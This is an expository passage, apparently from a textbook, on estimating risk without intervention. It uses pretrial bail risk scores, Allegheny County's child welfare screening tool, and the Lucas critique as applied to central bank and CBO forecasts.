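None of these methods shows whether a score improves judges' decisions. Two randomised trials tested this for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses the defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of a missed hearing, a new crime and a new violent crime, and comes with a recommendation to the judge.

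Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge the PSA if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd. The early results cover 1,891 people. The Utah trial, which Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyse, covers 9,855 cases in four counties. These percentages follow from the counts and rates that the two papers report:

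| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin: released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Wisconsin: missed a hearing | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Wisconsin: new criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Utah: released without cash bail | 18% | 24% |
| Utah: new criminal activity within two years | 16% | 17% |

In Wisconsin, the PSA made almost no difference overall. It may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but these data were preliminary. In Utah, judges released noticeably more people without bail with the PSA, and the small rise in new criminal activity could easily be due to chance. Utah judges decide from paper files without a hearing, so a score may influence them more than it would in a courtroom where lawyers can argue.

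Randomising the score identifies the model-unseen risk, the deployment effect and the change in needless bail, meaning bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can count needless bails directly, because the outcome without bail is missing for everyone given bail. But random assignment puts about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble without bail in both groups, so each extra one released without bail in the PSA group means one fewer needless bail. In Utah, people who got no bail and had no new arrest made up 16.1% of cases without the PSA and 20.6% with it, so the PSA prevented about 4.5 needless bails per 100 defendants. People who got no bail and did have a new arrest rose from 2.2% to 3.0% of cases. This reasoning holds only if the PSA affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, which is likely in Utah because defendants didn't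 know whether the judge had seen it.

The trial can't show how many of the remaining bails were needless, or how risky any particular kind of defendant would be without bail. Estimating either would require randomising bail itself or assuming exchangeability. That assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts, because the researchers obtained the files the judges had read, including the police officers' written accounts of each arrest. In Wisconsin, the researchers didn't know everything the lawyers had told the judge. Even in Utah, the result would be the risk without cash bail, which isn't quite the risk on release, because some defendants pay their bail and go home, while others stay in jail for reasons other than bail.

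### When judges overrule the algorithm

Judges often ignore an algorithm's recommendation, and they may have good reasons. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared the misconduct rate among defendants released by each judge in a large mid-Atlantic city with the rate the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Matching the share meant that strict judges gained no advantage from releasing fewer people. Some of the defendants the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers estimated the missing misconduct rates by extrapolating across judges.

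They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. On average, overruling it raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for everyone else.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

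Where judges' overrides are close to random, hidden confounding may be a smaller problem for estimating untreated risk than the worst-case bounds imply.

### From risk scores to triage scores

Even a perfect estimate of the risk on release doesn't show how much bail would reduce that risk. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk of a new arrest without bail, and bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 10% but leave the second's at 30%. Both get the same risk score, although bail would take money or freedom from the second without lowering the risk.

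*Triage Score* proposes using the outcomes under both decisions. It divides defendants into four groups:

| | No new arrest with bail | New arrest with bail |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest without bail | Safe | Backlash |
| New arrest without bail | Preventable | Hopeless |

Policymakers would then rate how good or bad each decision is for each group. For example, they might rate bail as worse for a "safe" defendant than for a "preventable" one, even though neither is arrested again after getting it. The paper sets out the framework but doesn't develop a working score for any court.

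The difficulty is that the records can't show how many defendants belong to each group. Suppose 30% of some group would have a new arrest without bail and 20% with it. Bail might have prevented 10% and harmed nobody, or prevented 30% and caused 20%. Imai and colleagues avoid having to choose by requiring the value of a decision to be a sum:

value of decision d = u(d, Y^d) + v(d′, Y^d′)

Here d′ is the option the judge did not take. One term depends on what happens after the decision, and the other on what would have happened after the alternative. Averages of these terms depend only on the 30% and the 20%, which researchers can estimate if exchangeability holds. However, this form doesn't let policymakers give a special value to a particular combination of outcomes. When there are only two options, according to the paper, any such sum is also equivalent to an ordinary calculation that leaves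 out the outcome under the alternative. The practical gain for a yes-or-no bail decision therefore comes from estimating the risk with bail as well as the risk without it.

In the Utah data, the researchers' choice of values often determined the conclusion. The worse they assumed bail to be, the better decisions made with the PSA looked. For some values, accounting for outcomes under bail led to recommending much less bail than a risk score alone would support.

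### Should courts ask who is risky or what would help?

Critics of pretrial scores argue that courts should ask which support would get a defendant back to court. Someone may miss a hearing because they forgot the date, couldn't find childcare or were using drugs. All three people could be scored at a 30% risk, but a reminder would help only the one who forgot. Labelling them all as risky also encourages judges to set bail or order detention.

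One reply is that measuring how much support reduces risk requires knowing what the risk would be without it. If a defendant has a 2% chance of missing a hearing, no programme can lower that chance by more than two percentage points, so a risk estimate at least shows where help could matter. Judges must also decide whom to release before most kinds of support can begin. But these arguments justify risk scores only as one input, since the people at highest risk aren't necessarily the ones support would help most.

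Angelova and colleagues provide a little evidence for the critics' view. They found that the most accurate judges were much more likely to order drug treatment or counselling, while the others relied more on cash bail. This doesn't prove that the treatment worked, because those judges were also better at choosing whom to release. A court could test whether support helps by offering reminders or transport to a random half of the people it releases. The trial would avoid the selective labels problem because everyone in it would have an outcome, but it couldn't show whether the same support would be enough for the people still in jail.

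## How is a family's risk without an investigation estimated?

When someone calls an American child welfare hotline to report a child in trouble, a call screener decides whether the agency should investigate the family. Investigation is the treatment here, so the untreated risk is the chance that the child comes to harm if the agency doesn't investigate.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has given its screeners a risk score since August 2016, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The tool, known as the AFST, uses county records such as earlier referrals and jail bookings to score each child in the household from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score, and the investigator never sees it. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, so the score affects only the other referrals,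 which mostly concern neglect and make up about 85% of the total. If the score is above 17 and the household includes a child of 16 or younger, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception.

### Which outcome should the model predict?

The AFST estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe the second version, which they built and tested on 45,801 records of children whose families the county had investigated. The referrals dated from 2010 to 2014, before a score could influence decisions. The model's AUC was 0.76.

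The risk of removal is a risk with treatment, so it can't be used to estimate a family's risk without an investigation. If the county never investigated anyone, no court would remove any child, however much danger the children were in. After a screener dismisses a call, a child can still be removed, but only if somebody calls again and the county investigates that time. Families the county doesn't investigate therefore have no useful outcome, like the detained defendants in the bail example.

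A low removal risk also doesn't mean that a family can safely be left alone. As with the asthma patients in the pneumonia model, the risk may be low only because investigators usually give such families effective help.

A new referral is a more suitable outcome because a teacher or neighbour can call again whether or not the county investigated. The first version of the AFST included a model that predicted new referrals for children whose calls the county had not investigated. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped this model because a high score could just reflect repeated calls in a custody dispute, and because Black children are especially overrepresented in referrals. The county therefore used an outcome more closely tied to serious harm but less suited to estimating risk without an investigation.

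| Outcome | Observable without an investigation? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered removal | Only after a later call | Depends on what the agency does |
| New referral | Yes | A call doesn't prove harm |
| Hospital treatment for an injury | Yes | Rare, and many injuries are accidents |

Vaithianathan and colleagues used hospital records to check the removal model. Children it classed as high-risk had 1.46 times the odds of later hospital treatment for an abusive injury. As a negative control, they also looked at cancer, which neglect shouldn't cause. The odds ratio for cancer was 1.23, which could have been due to chance. But among children who weren't Black, it was 1.68, slightly higher than their ratio of 1.60 for abusive injuries. The score may therefore partly identify children who go to hospital more often for any reason.

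### Two models of the next call

Coston and colleagues also studied over 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. Each call had more than 1,000 features, covering the allegation and the county's records on everyone involved. The outcome was a new referral within six months. The researchers fitted an ordinary model to all the calls and a counterfactual model to only those the county had not investigated, then scored both in three ways.

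| Scored on | Which model ranks calls better? | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded outcomes | Ordinary | Counterfactual model seems to overestimate risk |
| Uninvestigated calls only | About equal | About equal |
| All calls, with the doubly robust estimator | Counterfactual | Ordinary model underestimates risk |

Nobody knows the untreated outcomes, so Coston and colleagues also compared the predictions with what social workers did. If social workers are good judges of risk, predictions should be lowest for uninvestigated families, higher for investigated ones, higher again for those offered services, and highest where a child was removed. The counterfactual model's predictions followed this pattern. The ordinary model classified more cases as high-risk among uninvestigated families than in any other group.

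Among investigated families, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48 for predicting removal, slightly worse than guessing, while the counterfactual model's was 0.62. The county was investigating about half of all calls. If it had used the ordinary model to choose the half with the highest predicted risk, it would have selected just over half of the cases that ended in removal, about as many as with a coin toss. With the counterfactual model, it would have selected 73% of them.

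The ordinary model probably did so badly because intervention reduces later referrals. Once a court has removed a child, for example, people have less reason to report that child's home again. The model learned that families like this rarely have another referral and rated them as safe.

The counterfactual model does better in this comparison, but neither model was built to predict removal, and an AUC of 0.62 is modest. The comparison also assumes that the social workers were usually right.

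### Did the records contain what the screeners knew?

The counterfactual model assumes exchangeability. Coston and colleagues think this may be reasonable here because the records include the type of allegation and the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger.

Some evidence supports their view. A 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a study in which screeners' decisions followed their own ratings more closely than the AFST score. If the ratings capture most of what screeners noticed, little confounding should remain.

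But each rating has only three levels, and screeners know much more than the ratings record. They talk to the person who made the report and sometimes to schools and doctors, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The 2024 review also describes interviews in which screeners used details of the allegation to work out what was happening in the family. Two calls with the same ratings could therefore have sounded very different. If screeners tended to investigate the more worrying one, the model's estimate of risk without an investigation is too low.

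Because of a software fault during the AFST's first year, screeners saw some incorrect risk scores, yet their decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. They must have had other information about risk, but much of it may have come from the same county records that the model uses. The finding therefore doesn't settle whether the model's data lacked anything important.

A family counted as not investigated may still have had a home visit, because the county sometimes sends someone to check on a child before deciding whether to investigate. Such a family may fare differently from one that had no visit. The positivity assumption fails for abuse allegations, which the county always investigates. For neglect allegations, it still holds with the AFST in use because staff often overrule the tool. From December 2016 to November 2018, they followed only 61% of its default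 recommendations to investigate, so many high-scoring families were not investigated.

### Fairness if nobody had intervened

Researchers often test whether a model is fair by comparing its errors across groups. Coston and colleagues redefine three common tests using Y^0:

| Test | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Base rate parity | The share of people who would have the event if untreated |
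| Predictive parity | That share among people the model flags, and among those it doesn't |
| Equalised odds | The share flagged among people who would have the event if untreated, and among those who wouldn't |

The school example shows why the choice of outcome matters. Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, and 40 of each would fail without a tutor. The model flags exactly those 80 students. Twenty of the flagged boys get a tutor and pass, but none of the girls get one. Among the students who pass, the model flagged 20 of the 80 boys (25%) and none of the 60 girls. The model therefore looks biased against boys, even though it correctly identified every student who would fail without a tutor.

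Groups with equal observed outcomes can also have unequal needs. Two groups with the same observed rate have the same untreated rate only if intervention prevented the same number of events per person in both. That would be a coincidence if an agency intervenes more often in one group, or if its help works better for one group. Coston and colleagues prove that a similar coincidence is needed for a model that satisfies predictive parity or equalised odds on observed outcomes to satisfy the same criterion on untreated outcomes.

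"Correcting" a model on observed outcomes can thus make it less fair. In one of their simulations, 71% of one group and 40% of the other received an effective treatment. The original model's errors in predicting untreated outcomes were equal across the groups. Among people who would have had the event if untreated, its predictions fell short of 100% by an average of 50 percentage points in both groups. After a standard correction equalised the errors on observed outcomes, the model underestimated these people's risk more in the group treated less often, with an average shortfall of 64 points compared with 58 in the other group.

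In the Allegheny data, the counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated by race when scored on recorded outcomes, because the county had been more likely to investigate Black families. With doubly robust scoring, it was well calibrated for both Black and White families, and the ordinary model underestimated the risk for both.

### What happened after the county adopted the tool?

Two Stanford researchers evaluated the AFST for the county. Their first study, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), compared about 31,000 children referred before the county introduced the tool with about 34,000 referred afterwards. The tool did not increase the overall share of children investigated, but more of those investigated needed further action, meaning that the county opened a case or received another referral within two months. The investigators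 didn't know the scores, so the scores can't have influenced their decisions to open cases.

The rate of new referrals among uninvestigated children, the result that bears most directly on untreated risk, stayed the same overall and rose slightly for children aged 4 to 6. It should have fallen if the tool had helped screeners recognise which families they could leave alone. The county also stopped requiring home visits for that age group when it introduced the tool, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the scores.

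The second study, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), covered a later version of the AFST and used abuse referrals, which the tool doesn't affect, as a comparison group. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services), reports that investigations rose by two percentage points, with fewer among low-risk children and more among high-risk ones. New referrals within six months fell, but they rose in the comparison group. The share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18% in the comparison group, so the tool was probably not the main cause. The later period ran from October 2019 to March 2021, so the pandemic makes all these comparisons less certain.

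In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied the gap between referrals involving Black children and those involving only White children, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019 that screeners were free to dismiss. Two of the three researchers had helped build the tool.

| Gap between Black and White referrals | Before the AFST | Change afterwards |
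|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Investigated, with similar referrals and the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Child removed within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

The estimates in the first two rows assume the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. For removals, the researchers subtracted any change in the gap among abuse referrals to account for other county policies that affected both kinds of case. That estimate is less precise and is significant only at the 10% level. The screening gap widened again in later years, although the improvement lasted for families with the highest scores, where the default is to investigate.

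Rittenhouse and colleagues also used Y^0 to test whether the screeners were fair. They compared Black and White children with the same Y^0, which is whether the child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. Nobody can observe that outcome for investigated families, so the researchers calculated bounds. Before the AFST, screeners were about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate the Black children, and afterwards about 6 to 7 points more likely.

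By the researchers' measure, screeners also missed fewer serious cases. The share of referrals that screeners dismissed but that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for White children. This result has no comparison group because the county never dismisses abuse referrals. The measure also doesn't count children in danger whom nobody reported again.

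Much of the effect seems to depend on the default, so a score alone may have less effect. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored mid-range scores and rarely changed a decision to match the algorithm.

### Objections and the county's replies

Critics say the AFST predicts what the child welfare system will do rather than whether a child is in danger. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) says the decision to remove a child from home is reasonably independent of the agency, because a judge makes it and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. This is only a partial answer, since a judge sees only the cases the agency brings. The county also gave new referrals as an example of an independent outcome,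 but it has since dropped them.

Another objection concerns poverty and race. In a letter in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018), a critic argued that people often mistake poverty for neglect, and that a family reported for being poor may still be poor a year later. The county replies that the model doesn't use race and that it includes past reports, even unproven ones, because they help predict the outcome. The county accepts that other inputs, such as criminal history, may reflect racial bias and need monitoring. Predictive power is a weak defence if the outcome is biased in the same way as the inputs. If neighbours report poor families too readily, past reports will predict future ones very well, even when the children are safe. This is a bigger problem for the Coston model, which predicts new referrals, than for the current AFST.

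Erin Dalton, the department's director, defends the tool in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, arguing that staff shouldn't have to make around 15,000 of these decisions a year with such imperfect information. That is a good reason to give screeners a summary of the records, but it doesn't establish which outcome the summary should predict.

Some critics object to the whole approach. The county's 2024 review describes discussion groups in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others worried about surveillance and said the money would do more good if it went to families. The review replies that many of these concerns seem unjustified and points to the narrowing racial gaps. But that evidence comes from comparing the AFST with unaided screeners, and none of the evaluations compared it with giving families the money.

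## Why can an economic forecast fail when policy changes?

An economic forecast can fail when policy changes because people plan around the policy they expect. For example, firms and workers set prices and wages according to what they think the central bank will do. If the bank changes its policy, they change their plans, and relationships that economists estimated under the old policy may no longer hold.

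Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made this argument against the large statistical models that economists were using to advise governments. Those models had the general form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

Here y_t is the state of the economy in period t, x_t is policy, ε_t is chance, and θ is a set of numbers describing how people behave, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, then changed x to predict the effects of another policy. Lucas objected that θ depends on the rule policymakers follow, λ, so the model should contain θ(λ). A new rule changes both x and θ, but the economists' simulations changed only x.

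Such a model can still forecast well while the rule stays the same. Lucas accepted that the models of the time predicted the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters kept re-estimating and adjusting them. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the models could be used to compare policies. Similarly, a clinical model can accurately predict risk under current practice and still be badly wrong about risk without treatment.

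### What would 5% inflation do?

Suppose output depends on unexpected inflation as follows:

output above normal = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

The central bank aims for zero inflation, and the public expects zero. Inflation varies a little by chance. In years when it is 2%, output is 1% above normal, and in years when it is −2%, output is 1% below. An economist who plots output against inflation finds a line with a slope of 0.5 and concludes that 5% inflation would raise output by 2.5%. The bank then adopts a policy of 5% inflation without announcing it.

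| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0% | 0% | Normal |
| First year of the new policy | 5% | 0% | 2.5% above |
| Every later year | 5% | 5% | Normal |
| First year after returning to the old policy | 0% | 5% | 2.5% below |

The economist's prediction is right only in the first year of the policy. If the bank had announced the change and the public had believed it, the prediction would have been wrong from the start.

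This is a failure of consistency, not confounding, because surprise inflation of 5% is a different action from expected inflation of 5%. Even if the bank had set inflation each year by drawing lots, as in a randomised trial, the slope of 0.5 would correctly measure only the effect of surprise inflation and would not help predict the effect of a lasting policy.

When Lucas was writing, economists had used most of the major models to test whether permanently higher inflation would leave average unemployment unchanged. The models all implied that it would not. Lucas showed that they could give this answer even if it was false. Suppose inflation under the old policy tended to persist, so that people expected each year's rate to be 60% of the previous year's. The data would then follow

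output above normal = 0.5 × inflation − 0.3 × last year's inflation

Entering 5% inflation for every year gives 2.5 − 1.5, or output 1% above normal forever. But the 0.3 comes from the 60%, which describes the old policy. Using it for steady 5% inflation implies that people would expect 3% every year and never notice their mistake.

The 0.5 can change too. In Lucas's model, a seller sees the price of their own product rise and must guess whether customers want more of it or all prices are rising. Their response to a surprise is

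β × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where β is how strongly they respond to a real change in relative prices, τ² is the variance of relative prices, and σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. If β is 1 and the two variances are equal, the response is 0.5. If erratic policy makes σ² four times as large, sellers learn to put most price rises down to inflation, and the response falls to 0.2. A surprise inflation of 5% would then raise output by only 1%.

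### A tax credit that firms expect to end

Lucas also showed that the error could be large. Governments sometimes offer firms a tax credit for buying machinery, to stimulate investment in a recession. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such tax changes by assuming that firms regarded each one as permanent. But a firm has much more reason to buy now if it expects the credit to end.

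Let r be the yearly cost of capital, δ the share of a machine's value that wears out each year, and q the chance that a credit which is currently off will be on next year. If the credit never lasts more than a year, its effect on investment when it comes on, divided by the effect that the standard method predicts, is

[1 + r + q(1 − δ)] / (r + δ)

Hall and Jorgenson used 14% for r and 15% for δ. If the credit stays off for five years at a time on average, q is 0.2 and the ratio is 1.31/0.29, or about 4.5. If the credit returns almost immediately each time it ends, the ratio is about 7. These figures assume that firms buy all the machinery they want within a year. Lucas expected a somewhat smaller ratio with more realistic delays.

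The calculation also assumes that firms know how often the credit is introduced and withdrawn. Lucas thought economists could predict the effects of a rule that the public understands, provided they estimated how behaviour depends on the rule. He saw no way to predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions, because nobody can say what people would expect. That seems right for the credit introduced in 1962, because firms had no history from which to judge how long it would last.

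### Which policy does a forecast assume?

A doctor can predict what will happen if a patient takes no drug, but a central bank has no equivalent of doing nothing, because even leaving the interest rate alone is a policy. In November 2026, for example, the Bank of England raised its rate to 4% and expected inflation to reach about 5% by the middle of 2027. Keeping the rate at 4% would have left it below inflation, which encourages borrowing. Forecasters therefore have to say which policy they assume.

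| Assumed policy | Where it is in use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates stay constant | An alternative forecast that the Bank of England published for many years | Often nobody expects it to happen |
| Rates follow the path implied by market prices | Bank of England, European Central Bank | Policymakers may disagree with the market |
| Rates follow the central bank's own forecast | Norway, Sweden, New Zealand | The public may treat the forecast as a promise |
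| Current law stays in force | US Congressional Budget Office | Legislators often change the law |

*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) is a review by Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. He distinguishes an unconditional forecast, which predicts what will happen, from a conditional one, which predicts what would happen under stated assumptions. The Bank's main forecast is conditional, because it takes interest rates from financial markets and assumes that the government will do what it has announced on tax and spending.

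These assumptions led the Bank to publish some forecasts that its own policymakers probably didn't believe. In February 2021 it predicted high unemployment because the government hadn't yet announced an extension of its furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers idled by the pandemic. Almost everyone expected the extension. In August 2022 it predicted high inflation and a long recession, assuming that the government wouldn't help households with their energy bills. In November 2022 it again predicted a long recession, largely because it assumed the interest rates implied by market prices, which were probably higher than its policymakers expected.

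The market path is also strange to hold fixed, because it is mostly traders' guess at what the Bank will do. For years the Bank used its forecasts to send traders signals about rates. If a forecast showed inflation above the 2% target two or three years ahead, traders could infer that the Bank considered the assumed rates too low. They would then adjust their prices, so the assumed path would be out of date as soon as the Bank published the forecast.

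Bernanke recommended giving the main forecast less prominence and publishing alternative scenarios beside it. He deferred discussion of a bigger change, which was to replace the market path with the Bank's own forecast of rates. The Bank has since stopped describing its forecast as the policymakers' "best collective judgement" and now calls it a reasonable baseline that a majority of them accept. In April 2026, the Bank published three scenarios instead of a single forecast because of the war in Iran (Reuters, 2026). By July it had returned to a central projection with scenarios alongside.

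The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November still uses the market path, and applies it to all three versions of the future. The figures are for the last quarter of each year:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed interest rate | 3.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Inflation, central projection | 3.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Inflation if energy prices rise further | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
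| Inflation if demand weakens | 3.8% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The Bank wouldn't keep to the same interest rates in all three cases. Under one of its simulated policy rules, rates average 0.7 percentage points higher in the energy scenario than in the central projection, and 0.5 points lower in the weak-demand scenario. So the 1.2% in the last row resembles an untreated risk. It may be a good estimate of what would happen under the assumed rates, but policymakers who believe the estimate will try to prevent that outcome.

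### Scoring a forecast when policy turned out differently

If policymakers don't follow the policy a forecast assumed, the gap between the forecast and the outcome combines the effect of the policy change with any mistake the forecaster made about the economy.

The Bank of England reruns old forecasts to try to separate errors caused by wrong assumptions from other errors. British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. *Central reservations*, a speech by Taylor, a member of the Bank's policy committee, describes how staff broke down this error. They took the actual paths of interest rates, the exchange rate, energy prices and fiscal policy, subtracted the paths assumed in August 2021, and ran the differences through the models used for the August forecast.

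According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), energy prices explain about half of the error in the inflation forecast, and other global factors explain most of the rest. Interest rates rose further than the forecast assumed, which lowered inflation a little and so made the error smaller. But these surprises don't explain why inflation stayed high afterwards. The Bank's medium-term forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low after 2022, and the report suggests that firms and workers may have changed how they set prices and wages.

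This breakdown depends on the accuracy of the old models. To work out what the extra interest rate rises did, staff needed an estimate of how strongly rates affect inflation, and a rerun with the 2021 models assumes that this hadn't changed. Yet the same report finds some evidence that higher rates affected the economy faster than in the past. Researchers face the same difficulty when they take a drug's effect from trials and then assume the same effect when they check calibration.

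Would the Bank have done better with its own interest rate path? Bernanke's comparison of central banks gives little sign of it. The table shows the typical size of errors in inflation forecasts made a year ahead (the square root of the average squared error):

| | Interest rates assumed | 2015–19 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Market path | 0.6 points | 4.6 points |
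| European Central Bank | Market path | 0.7 points | 5.0 points |
| Sweden | Own path | 0.4 points | 5.0 points |
| New Zealand | Own path | 0.7 points | 4.2 points |
| Norway | Own path | 1.0 points | 3.6 points |

The countries faced different shocks, so this isn't a fair test of the assumptions. Interest rates also take a long time to affect inflation, so a wrong rate path should matter less for a one-year forecast than for a three-year one.

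The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, handles policy changes with simpler arithmetic. Its projections include existing laws but generally don't predict further policy changes (CBO, 2024). Before checking the accuracy of an old projection, CBO adds the estimated cost of laws Congress passed in the meantime, along with the extra interest on the national debt.

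Suppose CBO projects a deficit of $1,000 billion. Congress then passes a law that CBO expects to cost $100 billion, plus $3 billion in interest, and the deficit turns out to be $1,150 billion. The raw error is $150 billion. Subtracting the law's estimated cost and interest leaves an adjusted error of $47 billion. If the law actually cost $140 billion, $40 billion of the adjusted error comes from the cost estimate, not the original projection. CBO acknowledges that its adjusted errors include mistakes of this kind. But CBO made the cost estimates before anyone knew the outcome, so nobody can choose them later to make the projection look good.

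Adjusting a forecast for new laws doesn't account for other changes in policy. CBO's May 2022 projections for fiscal year 2023 were 11% too high for revenues and 9% too low for spending, according to its *Accuracy of Projections*. The deficit exceeded the projection by 3.9% of GDP, compared with an average error of 1.1% for such projections from 1985 to 2022. The largest causes were actions the administration took after CBO made the projection.

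Over longer periods, the state of the economy seems to matter more. CBO has overestimated revenues by an average of 1.2% for the coming budget year and 5.6% for the sixth year. A disproportionate share of the largest revenue errors came from projections that CBO made just before a recession.

Neither method fully answers Lucas's critique. Suppose current law ends a tax cut in two years, but firms expect Congress to extend it and invest as though it were permanent. A projection that assumes the cut will expire then combines tax revenue under one policy with investment by firms that expect another.

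### Modelling what people expect

The most direct response to Lucas is to build a structural model, which describes people's aims and constraints and uses them to predict behavior under each policy rule. In the inflation example, economists would estimate how output responds to surprise inflation, then calculate what inflation people would expect under the new rule. If the rule is 5% inflation every year, people will expect 5%, so the model correctly predicts no gain in output.

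*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* was an early attempt to address this problem. It kept the equations of two existing models and changed only the expectations, so that people in the models forecast as well as their information allowed. Many central banks now use models that start with the decisions of individual households and firms.

Such models can still build in the old policy by accident. According to Bernanke, the Bank of England's COMPASS model assumed that people always expect inflation to be 2% in the long run. This may be sensible while the Bank is meeting its target, but if the Bank allowed 5% inflation for ten years, the people in the model would still expect 2%, which is the mistake Lucas described. Bernanke recommended a new framework that doesn't take these expectations for granted.

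If people are good at forecasting policy, they should have considered that the rule might change. Yet in the usual simulation, a new rule arrives without warning and lasts forever. Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon argue that this makes Lucas's own approach to evaluating policy vulnerable to his critique, an argument Grossman discusses in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. The objection is strongest when the public can see a change coming, for example because an election is near.

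### Conditional forecasts and modest interventions

Other economists avoid detailed assumptions about behaviour by using a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables. To make a conditional forecast, they fix the future path of one variable, such as the interest rate, and calculate the probable paths of the others. Daniel Waggoner and Tao Zha's *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models* (1999) showed how to calculate the uncertainty around such a forecast, including the uncertainty in the model's estimated coefficients.

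A conditional forecast can answer two different questions. Suppose interest rates rise unexpectedly for two reasons. In a boom, the central bank raises rates by 1 point and inflation rises by 0.5 points anyway. At other times the bank raises rates by 1 point for reasons unrelated to the economy, and inflation falls by 0.3 points. If booms account for three-quarters of the variance in rates, then

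0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.3

An economist who learns only that rates are 1 point higher than expected should therefore predict 0.3 points more inflation. But if the bank decides to raise rates by 1 point, the economist should predict 0.3 points less inflation. Blood pressure drugs looked harmful in the New Zealand records for a similar reason. To estimate the effect of raising rates, economists must isolate policy shocks, which are changes in the interest rate that aren't a response to the economy.

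Even then, people might notice that policy has changed. In *Modest Policy Interventions*, Eric Leeper and Tao Zha (2003) propose checking whether a planned series of policy shocks would look unusual. An intervention is "modest" if it is too small to make people think that the central bank has adopted a new rule. Roughly, the test divides the total effect of the planned shocks by the standard deviation of the effect of ordinary shocks over the same period. A result above about 2 suggests that the intervention is not modest.

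Suppose the bank's ordinary surprises have a standard deviation of 0.25 points per quarter. One surprise rise of 0.25 points scores 1. Four in a row add up to 1 point, and the total of four ordinary surprises has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the score is 1/0.5 = 2. Eight in a row score 2.8. By then people will have realised that the bank is behaving differently, even though each rise is no larger than the first.

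Leeper and Zha found that many interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest in this sense. Their method is therefore useful for deciding next quarter's interest rate. It can't predict the effects of a new inflation target, because a new target is meant to change what people expect.

### Using policy shocks to evaluate a different rule

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that in many models, policy shocks under the old rule contain enough information to predict what would happen under a new one. The method needs both shocks that change the interest rate now and shocks that are news today about future rates.

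Suppose an oil shock raises inflation, and under the old rule the bank leaves its rate unchanged. Economists want to know what would have happened if the bank had always set its rate increase at half of the rise in inflation. They look for a mixture of policy shocks that produces the same interest rates as the new rule:

| | Rate this year | Rate next year | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
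|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | 0 | 0 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Surprise rate rise this year | +1.0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| News today of a rise next year | 0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | +1.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |

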